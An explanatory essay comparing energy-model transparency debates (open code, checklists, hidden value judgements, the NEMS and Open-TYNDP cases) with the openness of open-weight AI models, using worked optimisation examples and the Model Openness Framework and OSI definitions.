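# Open weights and comprehensible models: what energy policy's transparency checklists suggest about frontier AI

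## What are energy models, open-weight AI models and the terms used to compare them?

Governments use computer models built by others to make many decisions, and they can now download many of those models for free. Energy researchers have studied for about two decades whether a government that can download a model can also understand it, because energy policy relies on models of power plants, grids and fuel use. The question is newer in AI, where it arose when some developers began to publish the learned numbers inside their systems, known as weights. The energy field is a useful comparison because several of its researchers concluded that published code and data did not by themselves make a model understandable, and one group wrote a checklist of questions for authors to answer so that readers could find what they needed.

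The two kinds of model have little in common beyond the word, so it helps to look inside each.

### What an energy system model contains

An energy system model is a set of equations and data describing how a region produces, moves and uses energy. *Open code and data are not enough* (Pfenninger, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the modeller represents each technology by its costs and efficiencies, and software searches for the cheapest system that meets constraints such as a cap on emissions or a minimum share for certain technologies.

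An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, has all the parts. A town needs 100 units of electricity. Gas power costs 50 per unit and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit. Wind power costs 70 and emits nothing. The council wants emissions of no more than 20 tonnes. With G for units of gas power and W for units of wind power, the model is:

minimise 50G + 70W

subject to G + W = 100, 0.4G ≤ 20, and neither G nor W below zero

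The prices, the emission rate, the demand and the cap are inputs. The top line is the objective, and the line below it gives the constraints. The cap allows at most 50 units of gas, so the result is 50 units of each, at a cost of 6,000. Without the cap, the result is 100 units of gas at a cost of 5,000, with 40 tonnes of emissions. Real models apply the same logic to many technologies and regions, often hour by hour.

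An energy scenario study uses model runs like these to give advice. Researchers choose a question, gather data, run one or more models under several sets of assumptions, compare the outcomes with a baseline and write up their conclusions. For the town, they might report that halving emissions costs an extra 1,000 and recommend a wind farm.

A councillor reading that recommendation could easily miss that the model treats lowest cost as the goal. This is a normative assumption, a value judgement inside the model, and a council that cared more about local jobs might want a different plan. The councillor could also miss how much the result depends on the price of wind. If wind costs 51, the result is still half gas and half wind, but at 49 it is all wind and the emissions cap makes no difference. Pfenninger notes that models of this type are often sensitive to small changes in a few key numbers.

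Parts of an energy model can be checked against reality, such as an estimate of wind output from weather records. But the model explores possible futures rather than predicting one, and Pfenninger argues that nobody can validate it as a whole. He treats such models as thought experiments, so a reader needs to know why the modeller picked a number as well as what the number is. This matters because the models inform national decarbonisation strategies and guide renewable investments worth billions of euros, according to Eurac Research's *New framework organizes decades of challenges in bottom-up energy system modeling*. *Diagnostic Modelling* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a leading tool for energy decisions, but one that often remains opaque.

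### What an AI model contains

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the layout of the model's calculations, which people design and write as code. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they determine how the model turns input into output. A large model has many billions of weights.

Training produces the weights. At the start they are more or less random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program measures the error, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced it, and moves each weight a little in the better direction:

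new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions, in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Anyone trying to reconstruct how a model came to behave as it does would therefore need the materials from both stages.

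In the town's model, 70 is the price of wind power, and the person who entered it can explain why they chose it. A weight in a language model is unlabelled, and the model's developer can explain its value only as a result of training. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* draws a similar contrast between AI systems and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which people write in readable source code. According to the Initiative, AI systems develop behaviour that is often unpredictable and inexplicable, and even their creators struggle to repeat the training reliably. Researchers can recover some meaning from weights, but this takes specialised work.

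An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The download usually includes code for running the model, a licence and some documentation, but not the training data or the full training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often describe a release as open when they have shared only the weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on new data), but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

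The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in this way in January 2025. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), DeepSeek put the weights under a permissive software licence and withheld the training data, but documented its methods well enough for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to begin its own version within days. Open-weight models now come close to the frontier, the level of the most capable models. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth for intelligence, close behind the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

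### Degrees of openness

A model release can range from the weights alone to a complete set of components. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data branch, sorts releases into three classes according to which of 17 components the developer publishes. The components include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card, which summarises a dataset.

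| Release | What the developer publishes | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone (below the lowest class) | The weights, perhaps with code to run them | Run and fine-tune the model, if the licence allows |
| Class III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, modify and redistribute the model; build products |
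| Class II, Open Tooling Model | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluation, evaluation data, supporting tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
| Class I, Open Science Model | All of Class II, plus training datasets, data-processing code, weights from intermediate stages, a research paper | Analyse and audit the model from end to end; reproduce a similar one |

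In the right-hand column, LF AI & Data first mentions understanding at Class II, where it means understanding the training process, and mentions auditing only at Class I. A government with a Class III release has what it needs to use the model, but the accompanying technical report need not contain enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that DeepSeek R1 counted as Class III in January 2025.

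A Class I release is roughly what people mean by a fully open model, one that comes with its weights, training code, training data and documentation. The developer must provide the datasets but may do so under any licence. Most other parts must meet a stricter test. Slides on the framework from SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, define each part as either open or not, depending on whether its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and share it. A release's class depends on how many of its parts are open.

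In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published its Open Source AI Definition, a single pass-or-fail standard for the whole system. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data available publicly or from third parties and state where to get them. Data that the developer cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, need only be described in detail.

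Few models meet the Initiative's definition of open source. When volunteers tested models against it during drafting, five passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama 2 failed, as did models from X, Microsoft and Mistral. DeepSeek R1 is an "Open Model" under the Linux Foundation's scheme, but according to OpenUK it does not meet the Initiative's definition.

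The main dispute was over training data. In the week the definition appeared, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, attacked it in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024). He objected that the public cannot reproduce how a system was made without its training sets, and that the Initiative had refused to require enough disclosure of them because it did not want a definition that no existing system could meet. The Initiative replies that the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, so requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. It adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data.

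That answer seems good for someone who wants to adapt a model. It is weaker for someone who wants to study one, and the Initiative itself acknowledges that training data are important for study. An auditor might learn from a description of the data that the developer used text from medical forums, but would not learn whether that text included a particular false claim about a drug. Kühn says he does not know whether fully public training data are the only acceptable answer, and guesses that the question will take at least a decade to resolve.

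FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded by the definition a year later. OpenUK, which Brock runs, counts only 25 organisations that endorse it. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 acknowledged that the meaning of open-weight and open source AI "remains contested", and proposed some shared vocabulary. According to a summary by jomaris, a commenter on a technology news forum, "Open Weights" would cover only models under an open source licence, and "Weights Available" those under a proprietary one. Llama 2 would presumably fall in the second group, since its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate terms. In everyday use, "open-weight" still covers both groups. According to the same summary, the ministers were also stricter about data than the Initiative,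 excusing developers from publishing data only where the law or technical limits make it impossible.

### Openness, transparency and comprehensibility

All of these schemes mainly measure openness, which means that a model's parts are publicly available and people have legal permission to use them. Transparency means communicating the information a reader needs to follow, and perhaps reproduce, what was done. Comprehensibility is whether a particular reader can understand a model or its results well enough for the decision at hand. It depends on the reader and the decision as much as on the model, so no licence or document can guarantee it.

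The town's wind farm shows that a model can be open without being transparent, and transparent without being comprehensible. Suppose the consultants post their code and data online under a free licence, but the data file gives the cost of wind as 70 without citing a source or saying whether that includes the cable to the grid. The model is open but not transparent. It becomes transparent when the consultants publish 300 pages explaining where every number comes from and what every equation is for, and another modeller could then repeat the work. But a councillor with three days before the vote may still be unable to tell whether the wind farm is in the plan because wind is cheap or because of the emissions cap. She could learn this from one sentence explaining that the cap is the reason, and that without it wind would be chosen only if its price fell below 50. That sentence would help her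 even if the code were secret, although she would then have to take the consultants' word for it.

Comprehensibility comes in two kinds. Model comprehensibility is an expert's ability to retrace, compare and reproduce how a model produced its results. Results comprehensibility, which the councillor lacks, is a non-expert's ability to interpret what the results do and do not show. In AI, the expert's task would be to trace how a model's weights led to a given answer, and the non-expert's would be to read a safety test score without overestimating what it shows.

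Some energy researchers use "comprehensibility" more broadly. *Accuracy, robustness and comprehensibility* (Prina and Noussan, 2026), a review of energy models, also includes whether people trust the results and can act on them. It is better to treat trust separately, because people often trust models they do not understand and distrust some that they do.

### Who has to understand, and for what

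Pfenninger divides the users of energy models into modellers, experts who work with models or their results, and non-experts who receive the analysis. He argues that the further people are from the modelling, the harder it is for them to see where the important uncertainties lie and which assumptions are scientific or political. The readers who matter most for public decisions about energy and AI are policymakers, the public and technical staff at regulators.

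Technical staff at an energy regulator must decide whether a study's conclusion follows from its inputs and would still hold if those inputs changed within reason. Their counterparts in AI must decide whether a developer's claims about a model are accurate and which further tests to run. Both groups have the skills to use code and data, and they need model comprehensibility.

A minister deciding whether to pay for a power line or allow an AI model in a benefits office needs to know what the advice depends on, how wrong it might be and who made the value judgements in it, but will not read the code. With AI, the minister must also decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

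Members of the public decide whether to support a wind farm near their homes, whether to rely on what a chatbot tells them about a medicine, and whether to contest an official decision that an AI model helped to make. Few of them will download and examine a model themselves, so they depend on regulators, journalists and campaigners to examine it and explain what they find.

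## What did energy modellers gain by publishing code and data?

For most of the history of energy planning, outsiders could not inspect the models. Utilities, government agencies and research institutes built them and had no obligation to reveal their assumptions or methods, as Pfenninger, Hirth and colleagues (2017) point out in *Opening the black box of energy modelling*. This secrecy may have been acceptable when a few large companies ran the whole system, but it was harder to defend once governments used the models to justify climate policies and new power lines.

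The European Commission's Energy Roadmap 2050 relied on PRIMES, a proprietary model, for its key results, and the roadmap's advisory group said the model should be public. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency mainly paid consultants to develop and run closed models for its analyses of climate policy. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2012) cites both examples and argues that outsiders should be able to repeat any model analysis meant to inform public policy.

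### The argument for opening the models

Like Pfenninger, they start from the point that nobody can validate these models as a whole. They draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for validation. People must be able to observe what the model describes, its structure must stay constant over time, that structure must not depend on factors the model leaves out, and there must be enough data for a test. Energy models meet only the last condition. A 30-year projection takes 30 years to check, by which time it is useless for planning, and politics and technology will have changed the system in the meantime.

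That leaves verification, which means checking that the data are free of errors, that the assumptions can be found and that the equations do what the modeller intended. Peer review does not cover this, because referees need not rerun a model or audit its code. They judge a paper by the existing literature, their own intuition and the team's reputation. DeCarolis and colleagues cite an average of one to ten programming errors per thousand lines of code, and some energy models have many thousands of lines.

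Besides bugs, a model can have a normative assumption hidden in a single number. The discount rate, for example, sets how much less a model counts a cost or benefit for each year it lies in the future. Damage of €1,000 in 50 years counts as about €87 today at a rate of 5% a year, but about €608 at 1%. A reader who cannot change the rate and rerun the model has no direct way to tell how much the conclusion depends on it.

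In a how-to guide for researchers, Pfenninger and colleagues extend the argument from the model to the preparation of its data. Modellers often use one of several methods to shrink a year of hourly weather and demand data to a size a computer can handle. Studies comparing these methods found that the choice can change a model's conclusions. Someone with the finished data file but not the code that produced it would miss this effect.

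They also argue on practical grounds that sharing code and data saves groups from building the same thing several times, and that the public has already paid for much of the work. They are more cautious about public trust, writing only that opening up the reasoning behind decisions "may lessen public opposition" to new laws and infrastructure. They say that open code and data improve scientific quality, but on the condition that they lead to more transparency and reproducibility. Pfenninger's later paper is largely about how often that condition is not met.

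Modellers kept their work closed because they worried about losing intellectual property, novices misusing the model, having to support strangers and exposing untidy code. DeCarolis and colleagues reply that most of the intellectual value lies in the insights, that misuse is easier to spot when everyone can see the model, and that nobody is entitled to free technical support. Pfenninger and colleagues add that even modellers who want to publish their data may be unable to, because companies often supply commercially sensitive data under non-disclosure agreements.

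### How far open models spread

In 2012 DeCarolis and colleagues surveyed 12 models that had featured repeatedly at the field's main international workshop. Only three, AIM, DICE and OSeMOSYS, had code and data that anyone could download. Only OSeMOSYS came with a licence, and DeCarolis and colleagues took the lack of one to mean that people could use AIM and DICE freely. Pfenninger and colleagues later warned that nobody can legally use code that has no licence. Balmorel, whose release in March 2001 they treat as the start of open energy modelling, had no licence until 2017.

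After Balmorel, progress was slow until OSeMOSYS appeared in 2009 and another open framework, TEMOA, in 2010. (A framework is reusable code that becomes a model once someone adds data for a particular place.) Several dozen open projects followed. In September 2014, 28 people met in Berlin and founded the Open Energy Modelling Initiative, a grassroots network that promotes open code and data. About 190 people attended its Berlin workshop in January 2020, and in 2026 it met in Montréal, Cape Town and Freiburg. According to Huppmann (2020), by 2020 the field widely expected modellers to publish their code and data, and many journals required the data.

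Many energy models fell short of the expected openness. Chang and colleagues reviewed 54 modelling frameworks in 2021 and found that about half were open. A comparison of 40 modelling projects in Germany, reported in 2022, found that only eight were open. One study counted frameworks and the other counted projects, so the two figures do not show a decline. Neither figure measures how much people used the open models or whether governments relied on them.

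Regulators and grid operators in Europe and North America began to adopt open models in the early 2020s. The Canada Energy Regulator, for example, uses PyPSA, a free toolkit for modelling energy systems. In 2021 the European Union's research programme issued a call that specifically asked for open source energy models.

### What outsiders did with them

The clearest case of outsiders overturning a result involves DICE, a small model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus. His 2016 version put the economically best level of warming at about 3.5°C by 2100, far above the limits in the Paris Agreement. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues published a reworked DICE in *Nature Climate Change*. They corrected how the model handled carbon and heat, updated its estimates of climate damage, and replaced Nordhaus's weighting of future generations with the range of experts'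 views. Under about three-quarters of those views, the model's economically best path kept warming within 2°C.

Only part of this work corrected an error. How much weight to give future generations is a value judgement, and Nordhaus could reasonably defend his own. Economists had also argued about his discount rate for years without his code. But a public model let them work in the same framework and show how each change affected the answer, which is more useful to a government than rival models that give different answers.

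DICE was also unusually easy to examine in detail. Nordhaus has compared it to an iceberg, with a small set of visible equations resting on hundreds of studies. When DeCarolis and colleagues searched for publications on DICE in 2012, they found more than 250 relevant ones. AIM was just as public, but outsiders had adopted it much less. DeCarolis and colleagues attributed this to its greater complexity and regional focus.

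They also found that several teams had modified DICE and published results under a new model name, and that none had released the modified code. Open source licences did not oblige them to, because even the strictest common ones apply only when someone passes on the software, which publishing a journal article does not do. Releasing a model openly therefore does not ensure that later work based on it will be open. DeCarolis and colleagues proposed a new licence that would require anyone publishing results to publish the code behind them. Pfenninger and colleagues thought that another licence would create compatibility problems and wanted journals to impose the rule instead.

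Outsiders have also used open models to test plans they cared about. In the PAC scenarios project, environmental groups and others drew up a European energy path compatible with the Paris Agreement. PAC scenarios (2021) reports that modellers fed the project's data into an open model based on PyPSA. The runs gave new information about the reliability of each country's supply and the hourly flow of energy between countries. With a closed model, the project would have needed the model owner's cooperation.

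### Europe's network plans

The largest test of open modelling in official planning concerns Europe's Ten-Year Network Development Plan. The plan combines national grid plans with shared scenarios, and the Commission and member states use it as a basis for investment in cross-border links. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, drafts the electricity part, and its counterpart ENTSOG drafts the gas part. About 40 system operators take part. Open Energy Transition's *Interfacing Open Energy System Planning with ENTSO models* (2024) describes the process as complex and often hard to replicate.

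Open Energy Transition, a non-profit that develops open energy software, began working with ENTSO-E in September 2024 to see whether an open model could reproduce the 2024 plan. Charitable funders, including Breakthrough Energy and Google.org, paid for the work. The resulting model, Open-TYNDP, adapts an existing open model of Europe to follow the official process. The team released version 0.7 in May 2026, and Heikendorf (2026) announced in *New Open-TYNDP release and website* that the model's results were comparable with the official ones. The methods, assumptions and data processing are public.

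This is good evidence that open tools can handle planning on this scale, but weaker evidence that the plan is sound, since a copy that matches the original will share its questionable assumptions. The copy does let people change those assumptions and see what happens. The developers were judging their own work, and Open Energy Transition warns in its *Open-TYNDP* documentation that the model is not yet feature-complete.

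In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking over the drafting of the plan from ENTSO-E and ENTSOG. IDDRI (2026), a French policy institute, calls this the most politically contentious part of the Commission's grid package. IDDRI expected the package to be adopted by the end of 2026, after negotiations between the EU institutions. If the transfer goes through, the Commission will need its own modelling, and a public model that already follows the process would be an obvious starting point.

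### The National Energy Modeling System

The US government's main energy model shows that publishing a model can leave many difficulties unresolved. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, uses this model, the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), to produce its Annual Energy Outlook. Governments and companies rely on the outlook for planning, and the White House and Congress can ask for further analyses.

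NEMS has separate modules for sectors such as coal, electricity, transport and housing. For example, the electricity module calculates a price, the housing module calculates how much electricity households would buy at that price, and the electricity module runs again with the new demand. The modules keep exchanging prices and quantities until these stop changing much. Because each module needs only the others' results, EIA was able to write the modules in different programming languages over three decades.

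Outsiders have long been able to get the code. In 2011 they needed a password, and by 2019 they could download an encrypted file and ask a named EIA employee for the key. EIA's *Availability of the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS) Archive* reports that most people who had asked for the model found it too difficult or rigid to use. EIA had designed it for its own staff, who understood its structure. Users had to obtain several commercial software packages, some scenarios took 12 to 15 hours to run, and EIA had no budget to help anyone. Many people requested NEMS just to read the code or take data from its input files, which is a benefit of openness, but a much smaller benefit than being able to test the results.

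Researchers at Yale and Johns Hopkins did get the whole model running, but it took expertise from both universities. In a progress report published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they described buying hardware and software, fixing problems with compiling the code and reading the data, and making numerous other changes. They still had to verify that the model worked properly.

In May 2024 EIA put NEMS on the code-sharing site GitHub under a standard open source licence. On its *Open Source Code* page, EIA gave the familiar reasons of trust, better understanding, reproducible results and feedback from experts. The release settled the legal question and removed the password, but it did not make the model easier to run. EIA's installation instructions still listed commercial licences, a specific old version of one programming language and a component that its maker no longer supported.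 A typical run took 14 to 18 hours.

By then the head of EIA was Joseph DeCarolis, lead author of the 2012 paper, which had criticised the agency for doing little to help outsiders verify NEMS. His view had changed little. In *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration*, DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) write that the open code "remains difficult to understand and use", which they blame on its mix of languages and workflows. They call open source code "only a prerequisite to transparency", and say that other modellers must also be able to readily understand the code, data and documentation.

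Their answer was a successor called BlueSky. EIA would write every module in one language, Python, keep the data separate from the code, and build the documentation into the code itself. With a common language, the computer could also solve several modules together as one problem, instead of passing results back and forth. EIA released a prototype in October 2024, unusually early, so that outsiders could comment before the design was fixed. The prototype had three modules and made-up data, and EIA promised on its *BlueSky Prototype* page to work on a full version from 2025.

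That work stopped almost as soon as it was due to start. EIA released an update in April 2025 and then paused development, citing "resource constraints", according to its *BlueSky* (2024) page. The agency lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 staff that year, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Key US Energy Data Delayed or Suspended as DOGE Staff Cuts Bite* (2025). Volunteers had not taken over much of the work. By early 2026 four people had filed nine comments or bug reports on the prototype, and two EIA developers had made all the code changes. Outsiders may not have had much reason to contribute to a prototype with made-up data, but shared effort also depends on someone having the time to organise it.

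So EIA is improving the old model instead. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) still uses NEMS, but the agency has rewritten in Python most of the code that connects the modules and removed many outside software packages. It plans to move more modules to Python in the next year. According to EIA's *Download the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS)* (2026) page, the public can use the code to replicate the outlook. However, the economic growth forecasts, an important part of the system, come from a closed commercial model owned by S&P Global, and even EIA can choose only among the three growth scenarios that S&P supplies.

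## Why did energy researchers decide that open code and data were not enough?

Most of the researchers who made this argument supported open models, and Pfenninger had co-written a guide to opening them. They wanted more than openness because a government could have every file behind an energy study and still not know what the study's advice depended on. They gave two main reasons: most users of energy studies lack the skill and time to read the files, and some of the judgements that shape the advice are not in them.

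### Skill, transparency and information overload

The five researchers who wrote the energy transparency checklist, all members of a German research school on energy scenarios, made an early version of the argument in 2016. They said that readers need both technical skill and transparency to comprehend an energy scenario study. Following a study can demand a lot of skill, because it may combine several models built with different techniques. The group thought transparency was more important, because all research depends on it, but not sufficient.

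If understanding a model takes both transparency and skill, neither can make up for a lack of the other. Publishing the code does not help a minister who cannot read it, and an expert modeller can do little with a 20-page summary that leaves out the data.

The same group distinguished model comprehensibility from results comprehensibility. To interpret results, a non-expert needs to know, for instance, that a "business as usual" scenario shows one possible future and is not a forecast. The group described mistaking it for a forecast as a common misreading, and source code does not correct that.

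The researchers called open source an extreme case of transparency. It gives readers everything, from the emissions cap to the lines of code that convert units, and a newcomer needs a lot of time to tell which parts matter. They warned that this information overload could make a study less comprehensible for some readers.

The warning makes more sense when a team publishes its code instead of a summary than when it publishes both, since a minister with a good summary can ignore the code. Pfenninger similarly worries that open modelling could become a "box-ticking exercise", in which a team puts its code online with a suitable licence but outsiders have little hope of ever understanding it. The checklist group proposed offering information in layers, starting with a factsheet and ending with the source code. The group still thought that even limited access to the code made a study more transparent.

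While developing the checklist, the group also heard repeated criticism that studies did not explain how they got from model results to recommendations. A model run may show that a wind farm is part of the cheapest plan. To conclude that the government should subsidise the wind farm, someone has to add premises that are not in the code, about what governments are for and what else the money could buy.

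### A worked example

An invented region shows what else can be missing. It needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, which is 100 million megawatt-hours (MWh). It can import electricity for €45 per MWh or generate it locally for €50. With M for imports and L for local supply, both in TWh, the model minimises the yearly cost in millions of euros:

minimise 45M + 50L

subject to M + L = 100, and neither M nor L below zero

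Importing everything is the cheapest solution, at €4.5 billion a year. Supplying everything locally would cost €5.0 billion, about 11% more. The consultants who built the model recommend imports and publish their code and data under an open licence.

A reader who knows how to use the code can see both prices and that lowest cost is the only goal. If she changes the import price and runs the model again, she finds that it chooses imports only while they cost less than €50. She can also require the model to supply everything locally, and learn that this would cost the region an extra €500 million a year. If the consultants' report mentioned only the cheapest plan, this may be the most useful thing she finds, because a government might well pay 11% more for local jobs or for independence from its neighbours.

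But she will find nothing about power lines. To import 100 TWh, the region needs new lines through valleys where residents have blocked such projects before. The consultants never considered this, so the files contain no variable for it, no data and no comment. Suppose that if residents block the lines, the region has to run old power plants at €80 per MWh, which comes to €8 billion a year. If p is the probability of this happening, the expected yearly cost of relying on imports, in billions of euros, is:

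4.5(1 − p) + 8p = 4.5 + 3.5p

This is more than the €5.0 billion for local supply whenever p is above 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about one in seven. So a modest chance of public resistance would reverse the advice on cost alone, which a reader would not discover by rerunning the published model.

### Options that modellers leave out

*Open Models Are Not Enough* (Lombardi, Süsser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this problem in European energy modelling. Adding a limit to a cost-minimising model, for example on new power lines between countries, can never make the cheapest plan cheaper, because a limit only removes possible plans. Larger and more interconnected systems also cost less, up to a point, so a model with no limit on lines will tend to favour a continent-wide grid. Lombardi and colleagues consider this a necessary outcome of choosing to minimise cost while ignoring, for instance,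 whether the public would accept the infrastructure, rather than a finding.

They name two kinds of plan that modellers rarely consider as a result. One is a decentralised system, which would probably cost more but could keep more income in each region and be simpler politically. The other is "sufficiency", which means reducing energy demand by changing how people live. People who read only the model results may think such options do not exist.

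Lombardi and colleagues conclude that open code and data are necessary but not sufficient for an understandable model. Modellers leave out some options when they design the model, so inspecting the code and data is "unlikely to reveal them". Lombardi and colleagues want assumptions to be open too, and propose that every study come with a short statement of its main assumptions and deficiencies.

"Unlikely" seems right, since omissions are hard but not impossible to spot. A grid engineer might notice that the region's model has no limit on imports and ask why. But she could not learn from the code whether the consultants judged public resistance minor, left it out for lack of data, or never thought of it. Those three cases call for different responses, and she would need the consultants' own account to tell them apart.

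### Value judgements in the equations

Someone could in principle estimate how likely residents are to block a power line, but other hidden assumptions are answers to ethical questions, which no data will settle. Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020) argue in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling* that these assumptions often stay hidden even when modellers follow all the usual advice on openness. In their view, publishing the code and documentation does not by itself make such assumptions explicit, so a reader can see one without recognising it.

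One example from Bistline and colleagues is Negishi weights, a technique used in some models of the world economy and climate. An extra €100 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a model that simply maximised the world's total welfare would recommend moving large sums from rich countries to poor ones. Modellers can prevent this by giving welfare in rich countries just enough extra weight to cancel the difference. Model documentation, if it mentions the weights at all, often describes them in economic terms, such as equalising the "shadow price of capital". Bistline and colleagues would have it also say, in plain English, that the weights can have the effect of valuing lives lost in poorer countries less than lives lost in richer ones.

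Another example is an assumption that appears nowhere in the code. The leading models for estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, did not distinguish between rich and poor people within a country. The modellers therefore implicitly assumed that climate damage falls on a country's people in proportion to their income. The models had no number for this distribution, so a user who disagreed could not simply change it and run them again.

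Bistline and colleagues present the discount rate as a success story. Economists, philosophers and natural scientists have argued about it for decades, and modellers now often run their models with several rates. The disciplines never agreed on the right one, but anyone who follows the debate can find out what the choice involves and how much it matters. Bistline and colleagues credit the long argument between disciplines for this, and stress that meeting open source guidelines would not have achieved it. Modellers still don't always test several rates. For the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they put their scenarios in a public database but did not test whether other discounting assumptions would change the results.

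The researchers mainly recommend that modellers vary contested assumptions across the range of reasonable views and publish all the results. They recognise that a wide spread of answers might lead non-experts to doubt that models are useful, but they reply that people would learn which disagreements about values affect the outcome. That seems plausible for a minister who sees two or three clearly labelled cases, and much less plausible for one who receives several dozen.

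Bistline and colleagues are also less strict about open code than Lombardi and colleagues. They think that when a company cannot release its model, thorough documentation and a good set of test runs can let others check the main insights with a different model. If so, some checks don't require open code, although nobody can reproduce the exact numbers without it.

### Building models from documented parts

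Pfenninger argues that because nobody can validate an energy model as a whole, modellers should at least make its judgements and uncertainties clear. He takes this from "post-normal science", which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in 1993 for problems where the stakes and the uncertainty are high and people hold conflicting values. They argued that researchers working on such problems should make the values behind their work explicit and manage uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it.

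Modellers also need to understand models, because they reuse them. A team that has put a lot of time into a model for one question will naturally apply it to a second. The original choices may be wrong for the new question, and later users may no longer be able to tell which choices were made for the old one. The invented region's model might be a reasonable way to study how fuel prices affect costs, but a bad way to decide whether to build power lines. Open licences make this mistake easier because they let people who never met the original team reuse its model.

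Pfenninger proposes assembling models from "building blocks". A block is any set of code, data or assumptions that people can package, document, reuse and adapt. It could be a table of storage technologies with their costs and efficiencies, or a program that estimates how much electricity a fleet of electric cars will use. To answer a new question, a modeller would choose suitable blocks, adjust some, add one or two new ones and explain why they belong together.

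He expects this to help his three groups of users in different ways:

- Modellers could start from parts they already understand, and would not have to build each model from scratch.
- Experts who work with models or their results could check the part they know about. A transport specialist, for example, could examine the transport block without learning the rest of the model.
- Non-experts may not care about code or data, but could see from a short label what went into a model. Pfenninger compares this to food packaging. In the European Union, a label can identify an additive by its "E number", and a curious shopper can look up the details. He also points to model cards, which machine learning researchers proposed in 2019.

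Blocks would also help separate the parts people can test from those that are mainly judgement, such as assumptions about geopolitics. Pfenninger thinks modellers should compare blocks and perhaps standardise some of them. He opposes standardising whole models, which he says would lead to groupthink and fewer options.

He admits that all this takes extra work, that most of the benefits come in the longer term, and that people might combine blocks with conflicting assumptions. Experience with linked models suggests that the last problem is serious. The EU-funded SENTINEL project connected smaller models from different disciplines and used them to study questions such as how Europe could manage without Russian gas. Lombardi and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that linking the models was harder than expected. A key reason was that teams struggled to understand the assumptions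 implicit in each other's models.

The US government's NEMS has long consisted of separate modules, yet outsiders still found it very hard to use. Pfenninger's blocks would need good documentation and common data formats to be easier to use. Even then, a reader who understands every block may not see how they combine. In the invented region, for example, the result depends on which of two prices is lower, and nobody could learn that from even a perfect description of either price alone.

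### What modellers and users reported

Researchers have asked modellers and users about these problems, mainly through surveys and interviews. For *An expert survey to assess the current status and future challenges*, Scheller, Wiese and colleagues (2021) invited 571 energy modelling experts to rate the state of their field in 2020. Only 61 (about 11%) completed the survey, though they worked in 23 countries. They rated how well developed each topic was, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

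PhD students gave lower scores than other respondents on nearly everything related to using models in practice. The difference was statistically significant for all the questions on usability and most of those on documentation. Scheller and colleagues suggest that models may have become so complex that fully understanding one takes a lot of time and effort. Given these findings, Pfenninger worries that nobody outside an "insular caste of modeller-priests" will be able to understand energy models.

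The survey gives only modest support for that. It measured opinions about the field and did not test whether anyone understood a model. Scheller and colleagues also used a 10% significance threshold, rather than the more usual 5%, and made many comparisons, so some differences could be due to chance. Only a quarter of respondents said they fully opened both their code and data, so many of the difficulties may have involved closed models.

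The survey supports the complaint about missing options. Modellers rated how well their field handled different topics, and lifestyle changes and the distribution of costs and benefits were among the lowest-rated, with average scores of 2.3. The variety of energy supply technologies scored 3.7.

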